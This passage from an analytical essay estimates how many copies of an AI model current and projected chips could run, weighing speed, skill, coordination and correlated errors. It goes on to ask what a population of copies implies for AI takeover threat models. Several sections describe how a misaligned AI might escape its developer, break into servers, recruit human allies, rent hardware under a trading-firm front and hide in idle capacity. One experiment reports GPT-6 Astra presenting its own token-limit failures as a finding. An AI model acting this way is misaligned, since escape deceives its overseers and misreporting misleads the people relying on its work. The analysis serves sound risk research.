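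Davidson's allowance of 10 tokens per second for each copy is also debatable. People type at about 1.2 tokens per second and read at about 5.3. If a copy only has to match human typing speed, the same hardware can run about eight times as many copies.

### Dividing tokens by what a worker needs

We can estimate how many copies an AI could run from what an AI company already produces, without guessing about future training runs. In October 2025, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 generated in a day, then divided by the number of tokens a human worker gets through in a day.

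One estimate of OpenAI's output combines two methods. The first uses news reports to infer that the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ operations a day after allowing for the time chips spend waiting. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, so this hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second method starts from ChatGPT's traffic, estimated at about 4 billion messages a day averaging 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. The combined estimate has a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, more than 30 trillion a day, so the figure is at least plausible.

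The number of tokens a person needs for a day's work is much harder to estimate. If people think at about 380 words per minute, an eight-hour day contains around 240,000 tokens of thought. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. However, GPT-5 may accomplish less per token than a person does.

The Epoch AI researchers therefore also looked at software tasks that people had done while being timed by METR, an evaluation group. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. At that rate, a working day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's daily output would match the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

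The top of that interval is 750 times the bottom, so the median alone gives a false impression of precision. The median also applies only to tasks GPT-5 could do. The researchers said OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees, since most jobs included tasks the model could not do however many tokens it used.

Counting tokens has since become riskier because more of them now come from agents. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and human users for 1.4 trillion. Much of the agents' total was text they were rereading. An agent that rereads a long file before every step may process millions of tokens without doing more work than one that reads it once. Dividing total tokens by 240,000 therefore counts that rereading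 as extra workers.

### Why the brain gives a much smaller number

Some earlier estimates divided compute by the computing power of a human brain, often put at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, a brain performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would be enough for only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this figure as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, although the ratio is only about 70.

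Both calculations use the same hardware, so their results differ only because they assume different amounts of computation per worker. GPT-5 could produce 240,000 tokens, a day's worth of human thought by Epoch AI's conversion, with at most about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, 600 times less than the brain figure. Even if a day's work took 8 million tokens, GPT-5 would need at most about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, still 18 times less than the brain figure.

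So the brain figure is a poor guide to how many copies of GPT-5 could run. It might be a better guide for a future AI that can do everything a person can, if that turns out to take as much computation as a brain performs. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second is a tenth of the brain figure, so it gives ten times as many copies on the same hardware. The rest of the gap between his 300 million copies and these 100,000 brains arises because he assumed far more hardware.

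### Counting from memory chips

Epoch AI's more recent estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), covers the whole industry. It starts from high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. Manufacturers cannot make enough of it, so its supply limits AI chip production. Memory also affects how many sessions one chip can handle, because the chip must keep a working record of the text in each session.

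Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 million to 171 million agents using the most capable models could run at once. It uses projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, that memory could supply, then multiplies by the number of agents one such chip can run at the same time. In this estimate, an agent means a single session that runs without a break, using the sort of model that powers software-writing tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

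The number of copies depends heavily on the model. A chart in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) shows 30 million to 60 million agents if all the hardware runs Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. If it runs DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the figure is 1.9 billion, roughly 30 to 60 times as many.

Li and Bye also express these numbers as full-time equivalents. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that never stops puts in the hours of

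168 / 40 = 4.2 employees

Multiplying 33 million and 171 million by 4.2 gives roughly 140 million and 720 million full-time equivalents. Li and Bye round the upper figure to 700 million. The result for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 8 billion. The United States has about 342 million people, of whom around 100 million are knowledge workers.

The 2026 conversion counts only hours, whereas the 2025 estimate defined a worker as a certain amount of finished work. An agent that needs three hours for a task that takes a person one hour counts as 4.2 employees under the 2026 conversion, but as 1.4 by the amount of work it finishes. The jump from 7 million workers to hundreds of millions is therefore partly due to the change of unit. It also comes from counting all companies instead of one, and everything shipped through 2027 instead of the hardware of 2025.

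The chips may not all be running agents by then, either. Builders have to finish the data centres, and developers use many chips for training and experiments. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye suppose that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers. At that share, the full range falls to 7 million to 34 million agents. Even then, their main estimate implies annual revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion at current prices. The leading developers would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently. Unless demand rises faster than it has so far, there will be more capacity than customers want.

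A glut of chips could make an AI takeover easier. Idle chips are easier to rent, and a company with spare capacity may be slower to notice that someone else is using it.

### Do reasoning models shrink the population?

The more tokens an AI uses on each task, the fewer copies the same hardware can support. Since late 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. A population of 28 million human-equivalents falls to 2.8 million if the AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same work, and to 28,000 if it needs 1,000 times as many.

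A serious objection to the largest estimates is that the first AI able to do a difficult job is likely to be unusually expensive to run. In a 2023 report, Davidson similarly expected that developers would first be able to automate every task by using a huge amount of compute on each one, so the AI workforce would initially be smaller than the human one. A new AI might be good enough at planning and hacking to be dangerous while its developer could afford to run only a few thousand copies.

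The usual reply is that running costs will soon fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% per quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original price (0.53⁴) remains after a year, roughly a 13-fold drop.

On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in early 2025 at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question, roughly 725 times less.

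Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first becomes available, at 66% per quarter, or a factor of about 75 per year. Two years later, they fall 32% per quarter, or a factor of 4.7 per year. This supports the reply, because the steepest fall comes when an AI is new and expensive and has the fewest copies. If the whole fall in price came from needing less hardware, 10,000 copies could become 130,000 after one year at the average rate and 1.7 million after two, on the same number of chips.

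But part of the fall surely has other causes. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competition forces prices down. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so customers may pay less than the service costs. Neither a smaller profit margin nor a bigger subsidy lets a chip run more copies. Another reader, Mira, argued that the cost of finished work falls more slowly than the cost of test answers, because real work also involves retries, checking and a person's approval.

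A comparison with hardware gives some idea of how much of the fall could come from other causes. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its AI compute grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of compute therefore rose by a factor of about 1.8, far less than 13. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since prices also fall when smaller models match the scores of older, larger ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* describes cheap models quickly matching what had been the best available. This gain counts for our purposes because a smaller model leaves room for more copies.

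Whether the reply succeeds depends on what a takeover would require. If it requires a fixed level of ability, such as the skill to break into today's computer networks, copies at that level will become cheap and the population will grow quickly. But defenders will also have better AI by then. If a misaligned AI has to be at least as capable as the defenders' AI, what matters is the price of the best model at the time, and Roodman and Bye's figures don't show that price falling 13-fold a year. The estimate of 30 million to 60 million copies of Claude Fable 5 would then be a better guide than the 1.9 billion copies of a cheaper model.

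### Does the argument need hundreds of millions?

Karnofsky's essay argues that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. Working-age people would outnumber 300 million copies by about 16 to 1, but he calls 300 million "just a starting point". He thinks the AI population could quickly reach the billions if the copies earned money to rent more hardware or found ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

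In an appendix, he considers a world in which people deliberately limit human-level AI to a tiny fraction of the available compute. He thinks this could be dangerous too, because anyone who gained control of a lot of compute could then create many AIs. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, and have them rent more servers with money it earned, in an operation that might look like an ordinary trading firm from the outside.

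If that story is plausible, objections to the figure of 300 million barely weaken his conclusion. Dividing the number by 1,000 leaves 300,000 copies, many more than the handful in the appendix. This is a strength of the argument, but it also means that the calculation supports the conclusion less than it seems to. The important claim is that a small group of AIs could acquire hardware faster than people could find and stop them, and we can't test that by dividing training compute by the compute needed to run each copy.

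By the end of Karnofsky's story, the allies run "a huge number of AIs". The small group wins by becoming a large one, much as Cortés's 500 men did by gaining allies. A critic who thinks AI will remain very expensive to run can therefore still object that the group would need far more servers for each new copy and would be harder to pass off as a trading firm.

### How many would be on the same side?

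Estimates of the number of copies are easy to misuse because they cover different hardware. Li and Bye's 33 million to 171 million covers all the AI chips that the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027 could supply, whoever owns them and whichever company's models they run. Karnofsky's 300 million is for one developer using the hardware from one enormous training run. The figure of 7 million digital workers is for OpenAI alone in 2025. None of these is an estimate of how many copies would act together toward a goal that people had not intended.

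A single developer has much less hardware than the whole world does. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. If one developer had a tenth of the capacity that Li and Bye project, it could run about 3 million to 17 million of the frontier agents they describe.

The world total would be the right one to use if the number of copies could grow well beyond what the developer's own hardware allows. For example, a developer whose AI workers earned more than they cost could keep renting other companies' chips. Someone could steal the model file and publish it, after which people all over the world would run it. An AI that had escaped from its developer might try to spread to as many machines as it could.

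However, running more copies doesn't guarantee that they will work together. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that people consistently build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he leaves the reasons to later essays. He says little about how the systems would coordinate, beyond suggestions such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

He relies on the same assumption when he discusses a balance of power, in which the AIs of many companies and governments would keep each other in check. He argues that this won't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to cooperate against us. That is true, but models that competing companies trained separately would have to end up on the same side. Copies of one model are more natural allies, since they have the same training and probably similar goals. Even they would need a way to find each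 other and a reason to expect enough others to join.

Most copies also spend their time on tasks people give them. A customer can close a session at any moment, and a copy that neglects its task may attract attention. Karnofsky answers that misaligned copies could behave well until they saw a real chance of winning, as people often do before a revolution. In the meantime they would need somewhere to run that was safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters" and suggests human allies could own for them. Without one, the copies would depend on their opponents for electricity, and people could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers are.

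Suppose the world runs 100 million agents, of which 10 million are copies of one developer's misaligned model. If those copies can all communicate and are willing to act, the AI's force is 10 million. If the developer keeps customers' sessions apart, and only the 5,000 copies working on an internal research project can communicate, the force is 5,000. If every other company's AI joins all 10 million copies, the force is 100 million.

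The number of chips is the same in all three cases. The copies that don't join the revolt would probably keep working for people, so they count toward the human side. If 10 million copies revolted, people would still have 90 million agents. If only the 5,000 revolted, people would have nearly all 100 million, including almost 10 million copies of the same misaligned model.

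## How much is each copy worth, given its speed, skill and ability to work with others?

Ten million copies of a misaligned model might do the work of ten million people, a billion, or only a few thousand, depending on how fast each copy runs, what it can do, and how well it works with the others. Speed and skill also affect how many copies there can be. Unlike a general, someone running an AI model can exchange ten copies for roughly one that runs ten times as fast by changing how the chips divide their work.

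### The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones

To write one token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory. For a single session, this takes much longer than the arithmetic. But once the chip has fetched the parameters, it can use them for many sessions at once, so operators run sessions in batches. Each session added to a batch slows the others slightly, because it brings its own arithmetic and a working record that the chip also has to fetch. Larger batches therefore produce more text per chip but take longer to finish each piece. Operators can also speed up a session by spreading the model over several chips, but those chips then lose time exchanging results.

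*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a public test of this trade-off by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm replays 393 records of its own staff's Claude Code sessions on different chips, varying how many run at once. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists four AgentX results for one large Chinese model, Kimi K3, on Nvidia's B300 chip. The last column below is calculated from the other two and scaled so that the slowest setting has 120 copies.

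| Speed of each copy (tokens per second) | Total output per chip (tokens per second) | Relative number of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,083 | 120 |
| 100 | 4,051 | 40 |
| 150 | 2,075 | 14 |
| 200 | 2,027 | 10 |

Making each copy four times as fast leaves a twelfth as many copies, rather than a quarter, because the chip's total output also falls by two-thirds. The real drop in numbers is probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, because copies spend part of their time waiting for other programs to respond. A fast copy waits for a larger share of its time, which leaves room on the chip for others.

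Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens that Claude Fable 5.2 reads and $40 per million that it writes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that customers can have it run 2.5 times as fast for double the price. If the price reflects the cost, each token takes twice as much computing, so a copy running 2.5 times as fast uses five times as much hardware. The same chips could then run a fifth as many copies.

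### A million copies at fifty times human speed

The best-known description of a large population of fast copies is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagined a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He expected that by about 2027 the hardware used to train it could run "millions of instances", each absorbing information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

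These figures give a wide range of estimates. If speed is the only difference between copies and people, a million copies at 10 times human speed do as much thinking in a year as 10 million people, and five million copies at 100 times human speed do as much as 500 million. The upper ends of the two ranges may not be possible together, because the hardware that runs five million copies at 10 times human speed could run far fewer at 100 times.

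*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company would be able to use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. The company would have 15 million to 20 million H100-equivalents in total, which works out to about one H100-equivalent per copy. The other 94% would go to experiments, training, customers and producing training data. If the company used all its compute to run copies, it could run about 17 million at the same speed.

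Both forecasts make an implicit assumption about how fast people think when they refer to "human thinking speed". Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 600 words per minute. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of digital workers used 380 words per minute, which would make Dean's copies about 79 times as fast as people. On the same scale, the Kimi K3 copies in the table run at between 6 and 24 times human speed. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, report a top AgentX speed of 376 tokens per second with a smaller model, MiniMax M3, which is about 45 times human speed.

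AI models already write at speeds close to what Dean forecast. But if a copy produces text 24 times as fast as a person thinks and needs 10 times as many tokens to do the same job, it finishes the job only 2.4 times as fast.

### Is it better to have more copies or faster ones?

Let N be the number of copies and s their speed as a multiple of human speed. Suppose for now that the chips allow a fixed total of thinking, C, which can be split in any way:

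N × s = C

We can treat the copies as soldiers under Lanchester's laws, with each copy's effectiveness proportional to its speed. If N copies each run at speed s, they use total compute C = sN. Under the square law, their strength is sN², or CN, so doubling the number of copies and halving their speed makes the force twice as strong. Under the linear law, their strength is sN, so it equals C however the compute is split. For a task made of strictly sequential steps, only speed helps.

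With C set at 50 million, which matches Dean's forecast, the two extremes compare as follows.

| | 50 million copies at human speed | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Strength under the square law | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Strength under the linear law | 5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Time for one person-year of sequential steps | 1 year | About 7 days |

The slow force is 50 times as strong by the first measure and 50 times as slow by the last. This is only an illustration, because battle equations do not describe thinking. A copy working on a proof or software doesn't draw fire away from its colleagues the way an extra soldier does under the square law.

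A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, is closer to what the copies would be doing. Suppose a fraction f of a task has to happen in order, and the copies can divide the rest perfectly. Measured against the time one person would need, the task takes

T = f/s + (1 − f)/(Ns)

If N × s is fixed, the second term is the same for any split, while the first gets smaller as the copies get faster. Suppose a project needs 100 years of human labour, one year of which is sequential. Fifty million copies at human speed would take about a year, and a million copies at 50 times human speed would take about a week. In both cases, the other 99 years of labour would take about a minute.

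This makes speed look better than it is, because on real chips the total falls as copies run faster. In the Kimi K3 results, the choice is between 12 copies and a single copy that runs four times as fast. The 12 slow copies finish first if less than about 18% of the task is sequential. But with a thousand times as many chips, 12,000 slow copies beat 1,000 fast ones only if less than about 0.02% is sequential. The more copies an AI already has, the more it gains from making them faster instead of adding others.

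Sequential steps are common in the work AI agents do now. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* notes that an agent's next request often can't start until an earlier one has finished. For example, the agent may need to see whether a test passed before deciding what to change.

Waiting for other programs also limits how much an agent gains from a faster model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a test similar to AgentX, uses a typical delay of about one second per call to another program. In the AgentX records, an agent typically writes 444 tokens per turn. At 50 tokens per second, the writing takes about 9 seconds and the whole turn about 10. At 200 tokens per second, the turn takes a little over 3 seconds, so writing 4 times as fast makes the agent only about 3 times as fast overall. Even an infinitely fast model would finish these turns at most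 about 10 times as fast as the 50-token-per-second model.

A copy that needs a person's answer or the result of a laboratory experiment may wait for days, however fast it runs. Amodei also says in his essay that the response times of the physical world and of other software may limit the fast copies he describes. In a conflict, speed would therefore help most with work that stays inside computers. If defenders needed a day to notice an intrusion and respond, an AI running at 50 times human speed would have the equivalent of 50 days to think about its next moves.

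### Why many weak copies may not equal one able copy

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways a machine could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance is far beyond anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom expects speed superintelligence to excel at long chains of steps and collective superintelligence to excel at problems that divide into parts.

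Bostrom doubts that numbers can always make up for quality. He asks whether an office building full of hack writers could produce anything as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote largely alone.

For some tasks, we can calculate how many weak copies equal one able copy, and a modest difference in reliability can make that number large. Suppose a job has 50 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A copy that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job in 61% of attempts. A copy that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it in about 0.5% of attempts. About 180 of the weaker copies, each attempting the job separately, would have the same chance of at least one success as one attempt by the better copy.

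Even this exchange rate is favourable to the weak copies, because it holds only if somebody can recognise the one successful attempt among 180 and the failures do no damage. An AI trying to break into a well-guarded network unnoticed can't count on either, because the first clumsy attempt may alert the defenders. And if a weaker copy has no chance of completing some necessary step, no number of copies will succeed.

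The main objection is that weak copies don't have to stay weak. Bostrom argues that any of his three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. A large population of mediocre AI researchers might design a better model and then run that instead. How long this takes would depend on how well so many researchers can work together.

### What today's copies can and can't do

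Epoch AI tests whether current models have enough skill to replace its own employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports the latest round, from November. Six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its staff.

An earlier round helps explain what "not meeting the standard" means. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported results for six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Every piece of work would have been sent back for revision or rejected if an employee had submitted it.

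The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. A hundred copies of GPT-6 Astra would have produced the finding a hundred times faster, but it would still have been wrong unless one of them had noticed that the token limit was too low.

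A score of 65% also doesn't make a copy worth 65% of an employee. If a person has to check and repair all its work, the copy may save a lot of time or very little. Its value on a task jumps once it meets the standard, because nobody has to check each result any more. This has already happened with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates the work.

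Other observers rate the newest models more highly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but still finds important areas in which it performs much worse than people. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, since most jobs include at least a few tasks from those areas.

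For a takeover, an AI's ability at each task the plan requires matters more than its average ability. It can be dangerous without being able to design good graphics. One copy might be worth a hundred people at finding software flaws and nothing at judging whether a human ally is about to betray it. A single figure, such as "one copy equals 30 people", averages over these differences. A plan that needs both abilities fails at the weaker one unless the AI can find people to fill the gap.

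Skill also reduces the number of copies that fit on a chip, because the most capable models tend to be large. In the results from vLLM, 12 of Nvidia's GB300 chips run 256 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 21 per chip. The same type of chip runs only 3 sessions of the larger Kimi K3 at a similar speed. Choosing the larger model therefore reduces the number of copies by about six-sevenths. That would be wasteful for answering routine emails if both models are good enough, but worthwhile for a difficult attack on a computer network that only the larger model can carry out.

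### When does another copy stop helping?

If a factory and its workforce both double in size, output at least doubles, because the second factory can do exactly what the first one does. But two research teams that discover the same algorithm achieve no more than one, since anyone can use the discovery as soon as it exists. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, starts from this contrast and argues that standard models of AI progress overlook its consequences.

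Those models allow for diminishing returns, so twice as many researchers may produce less than twice the progress. But they also assume that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in the next ten minutes. They would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, before the factory worked better.

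He therefore adds another quantity, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes everything that lets people or AI systems divide work, carry out the parts at the same time and put the results together. A good simulator of the factory would count, because it would let engineers test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. At any given moment, useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer:

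useful research effort = the smaller of R and P

Here R is the research effort available and P is the amount that current methods can put to use. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 50,000, it progresses as fast as 50,000 researchers would. Adding another million would not speed it up, but doubling P to 100,000 would double the useful effort.

Trammell applies this to an intelligence explosion in which better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips. He sees three possible cases:

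- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows. The limit never matters, and the usual models are right.
- It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general. There is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Progress may be faster than before AI took over the research, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

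Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit in the past, so history contains little evidence about the other limit. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers, such as making each copy more intelligent. But he argues that the usual evidence isn't enough to show that an explosion will happen, let alone when.

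Part of the parallelization limit comes from experiments in which each computation depends on the previous result. More chips allow more of these experiments to run at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. The rest of the limit comes from the difficulty of coordinating so many researchers.

The argument applies to some parts of a takeover much more than to others. If each copy does paid work for a different customer, the millionth may earn about as much as the first, as long as there are enough customers. The same holds for copies that each try to persuade a different person. Designing a new weapon or planning a campaign is closer to research, where most of a million copies might have nothing useful to add. The same number of copies could therefore amount to a much larger force for raising money than for planning how to use it.

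### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can test directly whether a team of agents does better than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In the simplest design, agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without checking them. In the second, a coordinator assigned and reviewed the work. The third let all the agents talk to each other, and the fourth combined a coordinator with some direct conversation between agents.

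Each team had the same maximum number of steps as the single agent, so a larger team had fewer steps per member. The experiment therefore tested whether dividing a fixed amount of work among several copies helps. The effect varied greatly with the task. The figures below are changes in success relative to a single agent.

| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
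| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 63% for the best team. One team member could read regulatory filings while others looked at the news or the company's accounts, whereas a single agent ran out of steps before it had looked at everything.

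The Minecraft tasks were different because each step depended on the last. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

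Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. These tasks left less room for improvement, but the coordination overhead was just as high. If this pattern continues, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve, though people will presumably move on to harder tasks.

Kim and colleagues report that teams of separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. When the researchers compared task failure rates instead, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Checking work before passing it on helped by both measures, but it improved final results far less than the amplification figures suggest.

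There are other reasons to be cautious about the exact results. The software-fixing and terminal-command tests used only 20 problems for each combination, so small differences there mean little. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. The formula the researchers fitted to their data explains only 37% of the variation in performance, although it picked the best design for 87% of the cases they had held back. An AI with plenty of idle chips would also face a different choice, because it could give each new copy a full budget instead of a share of the existing one.

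In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looks for a similar effect among AI agents building applications by varying the size of the team. Token use per agent fell as the team grew, reached its lowest point at about 8 agents and then rose again. Total token use kept rising.

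A simple model shows how such a minimum can arise. Suppose the work itself takes W tokens, the agents share it equally, and each agent spends c tokens on communication for every member of the team. With n agents, each one uses

W/n + cn

This is smallest when n² = W/c, so a minimum at 8 agents means W is 64 times c. A team of 8 then spends half its tokens on communication and uses about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent would. A team of 16 uses about five times as many. One agent would therefore use the fewest tokens overall, and a team of 8 may not be the size that finishes soonest or produces the best application.

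An AI might be able to use more than eight copies despite the results of these experiments. Companies with 100,000 employees operate without everyone talking to everyone else. If each copy could manage eight others, seven levels below the top would be enough for more than two million copies. But information passes through such a structure as summaries, and each summary leaves something out. The experiments with small teams already show losses of this kind, but they provide little evidence of how quickly the losses would build up over seven levels.

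Trammell suggests that researchers give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. They could then see at what group size agents start to repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

### The advantages and costs of identical copies

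A new copy of an AI starts with the skills of its colleagues. It can also start with the same information about the project and read their code and experiment records immediately. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together usefully. He adds that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a competing company.

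Identical copies may also coordinate when they can't communicate. A copy can guess what another will do by considering what it would do in the same position. But this works only while their positions are similar, and copies begin to differ as soon as they start work. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that after ten interactions, agents' pictures of their situation overlapped by only 34%. Restoring a shared picture requires exchanging information, which uses tokens.

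Copies of one model are at a disadvantage because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as smart as Einstein, their biases would be highly correlated. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it.

We can see how costly this is when copies estimate something and average their answers. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, then n copies are as accurate as

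n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0, a thousand copies are worth a thousand. With a correlation of just 0.1, they are worth about 10, and a million copies are also worth about 10. The value 0.1 is only an example, but any correlation above zero sets a ceiling of 1/ρ that no number of copies can exceed.

Voting has the same weakness. Suppose 101 copies each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single copy. Having one copy review another's work has this weakness too, since the reviewer may miss a mistake for the same reason the first copy made it.

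Shared errors matter much less for work that doesn't depend on a variety of opinions. A million copies that each translate a different document are still worth a million translators, even if they all misunderstand the same idiom. In a conflict, however, an opponent could exploit the copies' similarity. A trick that deceives one copy would probably deceive the rest, whereas a human army contains at least a few people who would be suspicious.

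Trammell expects the lack of variety to be temporary. Developers can train copies further in different directions or let them learn from different experiences, and he thinks AI teams should eventually be more diverse than human ones. This is risky for a misaligned AI, because further training that makes its copies think differently could also give them different goals.

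## What does a share of the world's compute measure?

To judge how strong a force of AI copies is, we need to know how fast each one runs, how skilled it is and how well it works with the others. We can only guess at these things for an AI that doesn't exist yet. The chips that copies run on are easier to count, because a few companies design most of them and investors follow their sales closely.

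Measuring compute also avoids the choice between many slow copies and a few fast ones, because the hardware is the same either way.

Two users also can't use the same operations. Anyone can use a published algorithm, but if one user keeps a chip fully busy, no one else can use it. Shares of the existing compute add up to 100%, so one side can only increase its share by reducing another's. An AI with 10% of the world's compute faces opponents with nine times as much. If it takes another 10% from them, they have only four times as much. When Cortés took in the soldiers sent to arrest him, his force likewise grew while his opponents' shrank.

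### How much compute there is

The H100-equivalent compares chips by how many operations they can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI companies now use widely. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* come from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. The top of most of its 90% ranges is about twice the bottom, a much narrower spread than the 750-fold range for OpenAI's "digital workers".

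By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres need time to install them. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The total is much higher now. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Li reports, 20 million would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. A second estimate gives a similar total. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million that year. Epoch AI finds that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and at that rate buyers would add about 33 million in 2026, for a total of 53 million. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in a single quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI chips*), more than OpenAI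 was using at the end of 2025.

### Who uses it

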